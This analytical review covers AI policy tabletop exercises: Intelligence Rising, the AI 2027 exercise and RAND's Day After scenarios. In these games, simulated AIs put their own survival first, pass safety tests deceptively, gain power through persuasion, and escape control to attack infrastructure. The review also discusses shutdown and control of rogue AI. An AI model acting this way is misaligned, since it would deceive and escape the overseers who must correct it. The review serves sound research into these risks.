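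After these deductions, the findings that depend most on the players are that they refused to delay, that Chinese teams merged without prompting, and that players were ready to go to war over a technology that did not yet exist. The rules made an attack on the leader worth considering, but players in a few games used nuclear weapons without being required to.

### Western players as China

The facilitators found that players acting as the Chinese government tended to put safe AI first and to behave more consistently than the American team. They would assign researchers to safety, or have Tencent do so, and raise the subject with American companies. When China won, players had often also reduced the safety risks as far as they could. Both governments generally seemed more responsible than the companies.

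Most of the people playing China were from Europe or the United States. Apart from eight fully remote games, only one of the 43 took place outside those regions, in Singapore. The facilitators noticed that many players were much more comfortable in Western roles, and they doubted that a confident portrayal was necessarily accurate. So the finding is mainly about how Western people interested in AI imagine China, perhaps as a technocracy that plans decades ahead and can tell its companies what to do.

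The game also made it easier for China to be cautious. Its government faced no elections, its company usually cooperated, and facilitators let it nationalise that company without much trouble. A team in this position can invest in safety without worrying that voters or its own company will undo the work. A player who cares about AI safety might do the same with any country that had those advantages.

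A team can also reach a cautious ending by aggressive means. In Gruetzemacher's online session, the China player advocated safe AI partly to distract the Americans from his cyber build-up, and then invaded California. An observer who looked only at his long testing programme would think he had acted responsibly. He suspected that real Chinese politicians care more about their standing at home than about the international reputation he had been cultivating.

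The facilitators drew a real-world conclusion from this. Over the years they became more accepting of the idea of China winning an AI race, especially under an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. They describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values and argue that losing a race while keeping one's own system of government is far better than a global catastrophe. That argument does not depend on the games, but the further claim that China would be the more careful winner needs evidence that 43 sessions with mostly Western players cannot provide. They call for games in other parts of the world, with other audiences and other facilitators.

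### Whether players changed their minds

The facilitators believe the game made RTAI feel more plausible to players. They report that players' beliefs could change a lot, which had not been obvious to the facilitators at the outset. Players who arrived with confident views about the pace of AI left with more respect for the uncertainty, and many became more modest about planning after other teams wrecked their plans. The facilitators also think players came to appreciate how much cybersecurity and computing power matter, and that playing a rival helped them understand its motives.

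Players often objected to a future in which a single company grows rich enough to dominate the world. The facilitators wondered whether these objections reflected sound economic judgement or a failure of imagination, and pointed to the eighteenth-century East India Company as a precedent.

They also saw players' attention shift during a game. Players focused mostly on data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first couple of turns, particularly in games played before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and on catastrophic risks later. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes starting halfway through. Either change could be a sign of learning, but the shift in attention could also come from the technology tree, which puts the most dangerous systems at the top, so players meet them last. Teams could also champion safety to gain soft power.

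These findings all come from what facilitators saw and heard during and just after games, and the facilitators ask readers to treat them as impressions. People who have just spent four hours in an exciting game are likely to tell its designer that it made them think, but this doesn't show whether they thought differently a month later or did anything differently at work.

Better evidence may exist, since CSER states that the team surveys participants before and after play and that papers based on the results will appear "shortly". The preprint of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* lists the evaluation as forthcoming work by Mani and colleagues, and the *Futures* version says surveys and interviews will come "in due course". As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a published version.

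The best-documented changes of mind are therefore the facilitators'. All three grew more worried about an AI race, and above all about a war that starts because one state thinks another is about to deploy RTAI. They came to think that guaranteeing each side's autonomy was critical to avoiding such a war. They also concluded that giving companies and governments more information would not be enough unless their incentives changed. But ChatGPT appeared during the same years, and AI progress overtook many experts' forecasts, including the facilitators' own. The game's deliberately hurried timeline turned out more accurate than they had expected. Someone who followed the news closely between 2020 and 2024 might have become just as worried without ever playing the game.

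Surveying players just before and after the game would avoid much of that problem, because little happens in the outside world in four hours. It would not show whether players' new beliefs were better ones. One aim of the game is to convince players that AI could transform the world within a decade, but they may also come away thinking that governments always react too late, a belief that would come partly from the game's rules.

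## The AI Futures Project's superintelligence exercise

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a participant plays the AI systems, whose goals may or may not match their developers' goals, whereas in Intelligence Rising the teams own advanced AI and it never takes its own turn.

The AI Futures Project is a small American nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI. It is best known for AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one disastrous for humanity and one more hopeful. Players of the exercise start from roughly the same situation and play it out to an ending of their own.

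### How a session runs

A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The group has run more than 30 sessions. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Volunteers also run the exercise. In Munich, 18 people came to Parzival's *ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise*, which the hosts advertised as the first in Europe.

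The original version opens in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy. Research is speeding up on both sides. The organisers start there because it is the last point in their scenario that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think governments are unlikely to intervene heavily before a company has automated its research engineers, and that no company's security is likely to keep China out in the near future. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves.

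A later version opens in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes how it works. Players take the parts of the US government, the leading AI company's management, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. Players are meant to act as their real counterparts would with the same knowledge and incentives. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone else in the world and decides contested actions, rolling dice when the result is uncertain.

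### Playing the AI

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, describes a session in which he played the AI. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. The players representing the US president and the president's chief of staff sat opposite him, and the man on his left represented the whole AI safety community.

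Adler first rolled dice to determine the values of the AI he played. The organisers, like Adler, believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, so the game leaves to chance whether the first powerful AI shares human values. His roll produced an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. It became more capable every round, including at training its successors, at the pace forecast in AI 2027.

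Intelligence Rising also has a safety roll, but it happens when a team deploys its system, so players have no result to discover before then. In Adler's session, the result was set from the start, and the person playing the AI knew it. The other players could try to discover it by testing or questioning the AI, and the person playing it could respond to whatever they tried.

This makes trust hard to establish, because a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from its developers') has good reason to look helpful. In an invented example, a chief executive thinks there is an even chance that the AI shares the company's goals. An aligned AI would pass the company's safety test 95 per cent of the time, and a misaligned one would still pass 80 per cent of the time because it can guess what the testers want to see. A pass should therefore raise the executive's confidence only from 50 to 54 per cent.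 The same problem arises whenever the AI understands the test.

The executive still has to decide whether to let the AI run the company's research while a rival may be doing the same with a stolen copy. Stopping the AI later is harder, because by then it may be doing most of the research and advising the people who would have to order it stopped.

Adler pointed out that the format has a weakness because he is not a superintelligence. A real one would soon make better plans than his, so a session may understate what a hostile AI could do. A session could also overstate it, because the AI's player can say the AI has talked a general into something without having to persuade anyone at the table. The facilitator only has to agree that a very capable AI could have done it.

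### A good ending by luck

*AI 92 behind the curve*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), describes the exercise from a player's perspective. He took part in a version set in 2026 at The Curve, a conference in November 2024, before AI 2027 came out. His role was OpenAI, which he took to mean its chief executive, Sam Altman. When the United States merged its AI companies into one project, Altman lost a die roll for control of it, and Mowshowitz ended up playing Elon Musk.

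He gave his safety team what it insisted on and took its worries seriously, but did no more because he didn't think Altman would. He thought his portrayal was, if anything, generous. At one point his side tried to take its concerns about the AI to the president, who was busy with geopolitics and did not respond. The player representing NATO and other US allies kept pointing out how irrelevant those countries had made themselves, which became a running joke.

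Mowshowitz attributed the game's good ending to the dice, which had set the AIs' starting values to something close to true morality. He considered misaligned AIs far more likely in such a situation, and thought that with them the game would have ended badly one way or another. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work, and he presumed the AIs would have blocked a stricter one.

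He was most surprised by how strongly the game pulled players towards trusting the AIs and accepting that everyone was doomed if the AIs turned out to be misaligned. The AIs only had to seem helpful, without manipulating anyone, because each player expected the other players to hand over decisions anyway and did not want to lose to those players. Only a collective agreement could have prevented players from handing over decisions in this way.

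This is another race dynamic, but it concerns how much authority to give an AI as well as how fast to build one. The organisers contribute to it by having the AI improve on a schedule taken from a forecast, so a player who refuses its help falls further behind every half hour. The players' assumption that everyone else would give in also contributed. Mowshowitz also noticed that much depended on when the AI acquired certain abilities, above all superhuman persuasion.

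He wanted to see people with national security experience play. He had heard that the one time a somewhat similar group played, the game was "rather hopeful in key ways", and he wondered whether that would happen again.

### A careful America, then a careful China

Kokotajlo's group has also run variants of the exercise that change the character of one government to see what happens. One participant played two of them and described both on the forum LessWrong, without revealing his role or the other players' names.

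In the first game, the US administration was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the participant expects a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The game resembled the plan that *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

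In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered human extinction and American dominance through AI equally unacceptable. The other human players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AI's player drew its goals from a set that included good, bad and mixed ones. This time the AIs won easily.

The participant attributed this to bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause and the talks fail, it can go back to a race that it will probably win, so China accepts almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China could not get Brazil, an economic partner, to back its counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose Washington. But when China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government and a leading company that do not worry about losing control. In the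 second game, China still could not get a deal, even though it was ahead on safety and put everything into closing the gap in computing power.

Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. It had little time to do so, because the game started only about nine months before superintelligence was due.

The AI in the second game wanted power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies missed the problem because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. It gained influence largely by persuasion. Eventually, everyone in a position of influence needed an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited any quarrel between humans. Persuasion could make even a fairly obedient AI dangerous, because the humans it influenced could rewrite the document that set out how it should behave. The participant was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive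 as the ones in these games.

During a power struggle inside one company, it suddenly mattered who was physically at the computers writing the AI's standing instructions. Later, conventional missiles destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's chip factories more important, because a month of their output was a larger share of the computing power that remained.

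A reader objected that a few AI characters could not represent a future that would probably contain thousands or millions of AIs with different goals, since copies of one model behave differently under different instructions. The reply was that the game did have many factions, but the five largest controlled about 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. One company's AIs, all working from nearly the same instructions, made up a fifth of the total AI population at the start and more than half at one point.

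The two games roughly match what Bartels calls an alternative conditions game, with each condition run once. They differed in which government was competent, but also in the AI's goals, which were drawn at random each time. If the draw in the second game had produced goals more favorable to humans, they might have survived whatever China did. The argument about bargaining power is more useful than the two endings because people can check it against real figures on chips and trade.

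### What the organisers say usually happens

The AI Futures Project describes outcomes only in general terms. Most sessions end with the development of superintelligence. Sometimes governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions but not in others. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war.

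The starting position and the schedule explain some of this. The game begins just after a cyberattack, so further cyberattacks are unsurprising. Four hours leave room for at most eight half-hour turns, which would cover between 8 and 24 months. If superintelligence is about nine months away at the start, most full-length sessions will reach it unless the players stop it. The fact that most sessions end in superintelligence therefore mainly reflects the timetable. Data on how often players tried to stop it, and how often they succeeded, would be more informative.

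The exercise also helped to shape the scenario. The *AI 2027* site credits about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. Watching a dozen people look for weak points in a storyline is a sensible way to find steps that nobody would really take.

But AI 2027 also influences the exercises, because later sessions start from the published scenario and follow its pace. Any resemblance between those sessions and AI 2027 therefore isn't independent evidence that the scenario was right. The same caution applies to the recommendations in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project says also drew on tabletop exercises.

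### Objections

The exercise assumes faster AI progress than many experts expect, and somewhat faster than the AI Futures Project itself expected. In November 2025, the project added a note to the AI 2027 site saying that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI, not its median. Its forecasts have since moved back towards the exercise's timeline. In a 2026 update, it reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

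Even if the dates are right, the exercise assumes that automated research leads to superintelligence within months. A player who doubts this cannot express that doubt in the game. A session in which progress stalled after the first turn would show whether players hand over as much authority when they have more time.

In a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, someone who had played both this exercise and a much shorter one, The Endgame, wished he could trust the simulations to respond accurately to players' creative strategies. Both seemed to him limited by how quickly the facilitator could make ad hoc calls. "Reality" has a lot to settle in half an hour, because a dozen players can try anything and the AI may be active in every country at once.

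Outsiders could judge those calls more easily if they knew the rules. When *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* advertised for a developer, one reader asked for a write-up because he had found "precious little mechanical information" on the AI 2027 site. The odds of getting a misaligned AI would be especially useful to know, since the outcome of Mowshowitz's game depended on that roll.

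The same player also doubted that the AI Futures exercise, which he remembered as lasting more than six hours, was worth the extra time. He thought he had "maybe learned approximately as much" from The Endgame, which took 90 minutes. About 40 people played The Endgame over three rounds, and teams could attempt anything the game master allowed. One player's tentative impression is weak evidence, and having played the longer game may have helped him get more out of the shorter one. However, ministers are far more likely to have time for a 90-minute game.

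The group wants to reach people who will never attend a session through an online version that millions could play, possibly with language models as the other characters so that no facilitator is needed. That could also help with the problem Adler raised, that a human has to play an AI smarter than any human. Readers of these accounts have suggested giving that role to an AI, or to an online crowd that could plan faster than anyone at the table.

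## A rogue AI attack before a simulated US National Security Council

In RAND's Day After exercises, every player takes the role of a senior American official, and the AI appears only in briefings that the organisers wrote beforehand, so no player has to imitate a superintelligence. However, the AI can't react to anything the officials decide.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level members of the US National Security Council who meet to agree on advice for the president. They must respond to a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes what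 the players wanted to do and what they thought the government lacked.

### How a Day After exercise works

A session lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned office, but they don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis is normally set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are much as they are today unless the organisers specify a change.

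The exercise has two turns. In each, an expert briefs the group and answers questions, then the facilitator leads a discussion of goals, options and likely consequences. The players' fictional staffs have already drafted courses of action, which the players debate before recommending one to the president. The crisis usually gets worse in the second turn, and at the end the players reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also "backcast", or ask what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

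The organisers write both turns in advance, so the second begins the same way whatever the players recommend in the first. Because nobody has to judge what effect those recommendations would have, this is a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame, and it can't test whether the players' plan would have worked.

A notetaker listens for the key issues that the players' decisions depend on, the capabilities they wish they had, and the playbooks they wish already existed. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then use the notes from several runs to compile a list of each. The lists include needs that the discussion only implied, so readers can't always tell whether a player stated a need or an analyst inferred it. The method is also much better at finding gaps than strengths, because it has no category for things the government already does well.

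Smith and colleagues think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to handle mainly through policies made in advance, and they expect policy to develop through crises instead. Officials can still prepare for those crises, and the exercise takes only two hours so that it can reach many different kinds of people.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

RAND first used the format for nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises for the US Air Force, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Groups of 6 to 12 people advised an imaginary president on "The Day of" a critical change in the nuclear situation, and then on "The Day After" someone had used a nuclear weapon. Finally they went back to "The Day Before", months or years earlier, and considered which policies might have prevented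 the crisis. At each step they wrote the president a memo.

The researchers had considered a two-sided game in which another team would play the new nuclear power. They rejected it because the games might have diverged too much to compare and running them would have distracted the researchers from watching the players. The AI exercises keep this one-sided design. In Robot Insurgency, nobody represents China, so nobody can contradict what the American players assume about it.

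Millot and colleagues did not claim that their results were statistically relevant. They deliberately picked participants from people who work on American defence policy, and 39 of the 239 came from RAND itself.

Two of the three researchers applied the format to cyberattacks in 1995. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) describe a crisis set around 2000, in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia while unidentified attackers sabotage telephone networks and transport systems in the United States and Saudi Arabia. They ran the exercise six times in five months, and more than 170 people took part over the whole project. Like the 2025 players, the participants had to respond to attacks of uncertain origin on American infrastructure, so their decisions help to show which of the 2025 findings have anything to do with AI.

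The AI series is now much larger than either of these. By October 2025, according to Girven, a member of the RAND team, it had included 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That is 13 or 14 people per two-hour session, which fits the format. An undated RAND web page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, reports "hundreds" of simulations but does not break them down by scenario. Individual after-action reports cover far fewer runs. One of the larger reports, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants.

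### Who played the officials

Robot Insurgency had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former US government officials.

| Players | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
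| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The officials were concentrated in the fourth exercise, which had no analysts. In the first three, analysts outnumbered officials 33 to 6, and nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts. So findings about what "participants" wanted mostly reflect the views of analysts playing cabinet members.

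The officials who took part included former deputy secretaries and other senior political appointees, along with current officials from the intelligence agencies and departments such as Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce. But RAND found many of them through their work on AI policy, their interest in the subject or a recommendation from its own AI experts. A real Principals Committee would probably include more people who had hardly thought about rogue AI, and perhaps some who didn't believe it could happen.

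### Turn 1: an attack with several suspects

The scenario opens in late 2025 or early 2026, somewhat sooner than the format's usual 12 to 18 months ahead. Someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. The attacks have caused deaths in Los Angeles and disruptions across the United States, and an intelligence assessment reports similar attacks worldwide. The government doesn't know who is responsible. Its options include shutting down digital systems and taking military action against the countries it suspects.

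All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, largely because the answer would determine how to treat China. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, the two countries would have to cooperate to lock down networks before it spread further.

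Players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation on a shared emergency. If China was innocent, mobilising would antagonise the partner that mattered most against a rogue AI, and might start a war. But cooperation could show China which American defences had failed, which would be dangerous if it was behind the attack.

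The choice may be less stark than the players believed. A government could put its forces on alert without moving them, tell Beijing why, and ask for technical help in the same call. Whether that would work depends on how Chinese leaders interpreted it, which a one-sided exercise can't test. The players asked for two things that would make it easier to wait for better evidence: flexible ways to deter states from exploiting the crisis, and a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up in advance so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

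The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" options. They proposed strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The term "no-regret" somewhat understates the possible harm, since isolating a data centre also cuts off the businesses and hospitals that rely on it. The players knew that emergency measures could do a lot of damage, and wanted estimates of the social and economic effects before ordering them.

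Every group also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. Players said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures.

### Switching off the right machines

In all four exercises, players wanted to shut down cyber-physical systems that might be infected but doubted that the government could do it. In these systems, a computer controls something physical, such as a car or a water pump. Switching them all off could do more damage than the attack, so players wanted to pick out the riskiest ones.

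To do that, the government would need to know which systems were in use and who could turn them off. The players didn't have this information. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to protect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. The list covers whole areas of the economy, such as water, and is too broad to identify a particular pumping station to disconnect.

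The government would also need help from the companies that make and operate the systems, including foreign manufacturers, since many of the robots might be imported. While backcasting, two groups discussed a proposal to require shutdown switches and raised concerns about security, civil rights and the large number of companies involved. Some players thought the switches would have to be physical parts of the machines. An attacker who controls a robot's software can make it ignore a command to stop.

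The government would depend on companies for knowledge as well. Players wanted to capture copies of the AI model, analyse them quickly, and find out who had made or owned it and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. Many pointed out that most people with the skills to do this work in the private sector. Even basic facts about what the AI was doing would have to come from whoever owned or ran the affected networks.

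Players were unsure whether the government should build its own team or arrange for AI companies to provide experts at short notice. A partnership would give the government access to people it might be unable to hire. But if the agents had come from one of those companies, that company would have a conflict of interest in helping with the investigation.

### Turn 2: an AI that does not communicate

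A week later in game time, the committee meets again and receives confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems around the world and started taking control of factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible at this stage. Every group still wanted to attack the AI but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One of the organisers, Vermeer (2025), followed this up in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, which examines high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the global internet and specialised AI tools as possible countermeasures.

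All four groups considered it vital to cooperate with other countries, including China. They also assumed that much critical infrastructure was compromised, perhaps beyond repair, and wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. The AI stayed silent, so players had to guess its goals. They wanted to understand better what might motivate a rogue AI and how to communicate with one.

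These plans required the government to coordinate with companies, foreign governments and civil society on a large scale. Players in only one of the four exercises pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications networks they would need for this, and they asked for a secure means of communication that would still work. Players in the other groups had only two hours and may have noticed the problem without mentioning it. But a government could easily make the same mistake, and checking existing emergency plans for it would take little effort.

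### The five playbooks

Smith and colleagues list five playbooks that players wanted, although they don't always say how many groups asked for each.

| Playbook | What players wanted it to do | Where it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Public messaging | Explain the risks and guide people towards helping | Two exercises |
| Diplomatic channels | Start international cooperation quickly, against either a hostile state or a rogue AI | All four |
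| Targeted shutdown | Disconnect vulnerable infrastructure without catastrophic effects on residents | All four wanted to be able to do this; no count for the plan itself |
| Continuity of AI research | Keep developing AI for cyberdefence during an attack | Some players in all four |
| Rules of engagement | Guide the government in dealing with an autonomous AI in its networks | No count given |

In the two exercises that discussed public messaging, players agreed that the government needed it but disagreed about what to ask people to do. Some thought the threat might justify a form of civil defence, in which civilians could even destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck systems the country needed to get through the crisis. Players reached no consensus in either exercise, so an official drafting this playbook would still have to decide what to ask of the public.

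The research playbook came from players who expected that only AI could defend against AI-enabled attacks. It could easily conflict with the shutdown playbook, because developing AI quickly takes data centres, and players also wanted to isolate any that might be compromised. Someone would have to decide which data centres to keep running and how to tell that they hadn't been compromised.

The playbooks in the list are still only titles with a sentence or two of purpose, and none of them specifies who gives the order. The first question to come out of the 1995 cyberattack exercises was "who should be in charge?", and participants widely agreed that the government needed a single point of leadership in the president's own office. The seven key issues from Robot Insurgency include nothing similar. One reason may be that the 1995 exercises included a final step on preparing in advance, when questions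 of organisation come up, whereas only some Day After AGI groups backcast.

### Which findings the organisers built in

Attribution is the first of the report's key takeaways, but the organisers steered players towards it by withholding the culprit's identity, supplying several suspects and asking players to discuss who was responsible. The finding about China is more informative because it shows why identifying the culprit matters so much. The organisers didn't tell players that the right response to one suspect would rule out the right response to another.

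The scenario also had the government considering shutdown in turn 1. The players added doubts about whether it was possible and details of what it would take.

The players' pessimistic verdict on turn 2 follows almost directly from the scenario. The organisers had spread the agents through the world's networks before the players could act, so only preparation could have helped. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the extent of this spread led players to their view. They also say that they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control", so the exercises are not evidence of how likely such an attack is.

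The players' wish to cooperate with China in turn 2 is harder to assess. An AI that threatens every country and won't negotiate is close to an ideal case for cooperation. But the players could have concentrated on protecting the United States, or suspected that China had released the agents, so it is informative that four groups of American security specialists all chose cooperation, though nobody knows whether China would have agreed.

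The 1995 exercises provide a rough check on the other results. Those players also struggled to identify the attacker and doubted that anyone could shut down infrastructure during a crisis, so these two problems are at least thirty years old and not specific to AI. In 2025, AI added the need to analyse a model, dependence on the companies that understand such models, and an attacker whose motives nobody could guess.

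The two sets of players differed more in what they wanted to do. Most groups in 1995 were very cautious about military escalation, and several chose cautious options because they feared further attacks. Players in 2025 said the same fear would make them more aggressive. Most of the 1995 groups also thought dramatic defensive action would "do more harm than good", while every group in 2025 wanted at least a selective shutdown.

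The scenarios differ too much for anyone to be sure why. The earlier crisis centred on a possible war in the Persian Gulf, whereas in Robot Insurgency the compromised machines had killed people in an American city. The 1995 series also included four-star officers and company chief executives, who may have been more wary of escalation than a group of analysts. But the contrast suggests that not knowing the culprit doesn't by itself make officials bold or cautious.

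### What four runs can support

If the groups came up with their points independently, all four are unlikely to raise the same one by chance. If only half of all such groups would raise a point, all four would do so about 6 per cent of the time. But the groups may not have been independent, because the organisers made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. They don't say what they changed. If they added an option that an early group had asked for, later groups would have discussed it simply because they were given it.

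It would also help to know which group raised each point. The questions about attribution, the doubts about shutting systems down and the wish for a back channel to China came up in all four exercises, including the fourth, where every player was a current or former official. The request for secure communications came up in one exercise and the interest in public messaging in two, and analysts may have been the majority in all of those.

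Taking part may also have made players more worried. In 1995, Molander and colleagues noticed that in the great majority of groups, people came to see the threat as more serious as the exercise went on. The same had happened to the researchers themselves as they worked on the problem and saw more and more difficulties without solutions. Two hours spent on a simulated catastrophe could worry anyone, whether or not the threat is real. A list of missing capabilities drawn up at the end of such a session is likely to be long, and players didn't have to say what they would give up to pay for them.

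Smith and colleagues treat their lists as a starting point. They suggest that future runs could give players the ability to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or assume that the government has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Other players could criticise a finished playbook. Comparing groups with and without rapid attribution, the capability at the top of the list, would show whether it leads to better decisions. Bartels calls this design an alternative conditions game.

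Turn 2 already gives some reason for doubt. By then the players knew who had attacked them, which settled whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner. But they still didn't know how to stop the AI, which systems to disconnect first or what to tell the public.

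## Exercises on an AI race between the United States and China

Once the players in Robot Insurgency knew that an AI had attacked them, they wanted China's help. In three other RAND exercises, China is the rival. In Two Moonshots, China sets out to build AGI within a year. In Cyber Surprise, it suddenly fields a superior AI for cyber operations. Breakwater is about preventive attack, in which a country strikes a rival now because it expects the rival to be stronger later.

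### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots. The exercise uses the Day After format, so every player advises the US president and China appears only in the briefings. Six runs at the format's usual size would have filled 60 to 96 seats.

In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. For comparison, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a forecast that put annual private investment in AI at about the same amount. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for direct government support, saying its technology has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI.

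Each turn depended on a technical claim that the players had to judge for themselves. China's deadline might have been unrealistic, and a company that wants government support has a reason to exaggerate. Players therefore wanted the government to understand frontier AI development at home and abroad, and to have a framework for dealing with the companies before it needed one.

Players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These remedies assume different bottlenecks, and classified data won't help much if the companies are short of electricity. Holding such data also makes a company a more attractive target for spies.

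Players disagreed mainly about what the United States would lose if China won the race. Those who saw falling behind China as the greater threat wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, and those who thought it would were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations between the two nuclear powers.

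Players' sense of urgency depended partly on what they thought "AGI" meant. Those who expected it to give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. The key takeaways do not include the number of players on each side, so it is unclear which side a typical group would favour.

The scenario leaves open whether China can reach AGI but largely assumes that it wants to. Outside the exercise, that is far from settled. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes China's approach as a messy and still-developing mix. It finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not yet guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley. A group that started from this description might have spent its first hour discussing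 what China was trying to do.

### Cyber Surprise

RAND also ran Cyber Surprise six times, and reported on it in March 2026. Players favoured an aggressive response. They had reasons to, because in this scenario a superior cyber AI already exists and could be inside American networks while the committee is still discussing what to do. A moonshot, by contrast, may fail, and a government has months to find out.

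The players looked for things to steal, disrupt or build, and these options carry very different risks. Building an equivalent system is the least provocative but probably the slowest. Disruption could work sooner, but China might notice, and it would still have the better cyber weapon to retaliate with. Theft could close the gap without breaking anything, if it can get past defenses run by a system like the one being stolen. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first.

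Players also had to decide whether to disclose what they knew. A warning would help banks, hospitals and allies protect themselves, but it would also reveal to Beijing that the Americans had found out, and perhaps how. A government could privately warn a few network operators, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise put players on the same imaginary committee. Players favored cooperation with China in the first, were split in the second, and favored aggression in the third. Each exercise had different players, but the different crises probably explain more of the variation. Players have reason to work with China against an AI that threatens everyone, and to oppose it when the threat is a Chinese weapon. None of the three results shows what American officials generally want to do about China and AI.

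### Who plays China

A one-sided exercise can show what American advisers would recommend, what they would want to know first and where they would disagree, but not whether their recommendations would start a war. That depends on China's response, which the organisers of a Day After exercise write in advance.

Such an exercise also cannot show how the other side would misread a move. Suppose American hackers enter a Chinese data centre to copy a model. The Chinese engineers who discover them might think they are about to destroy it, because the early steps of theft and sabotage look much the same. Abraham and colleagues describe the general problem, known as the security dilemma, in which countries that try to protect themselves end up threatening others, especially when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. In the exercise, an American player may sincerely call the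 operation defensive, and no player is assigned to dispute that.

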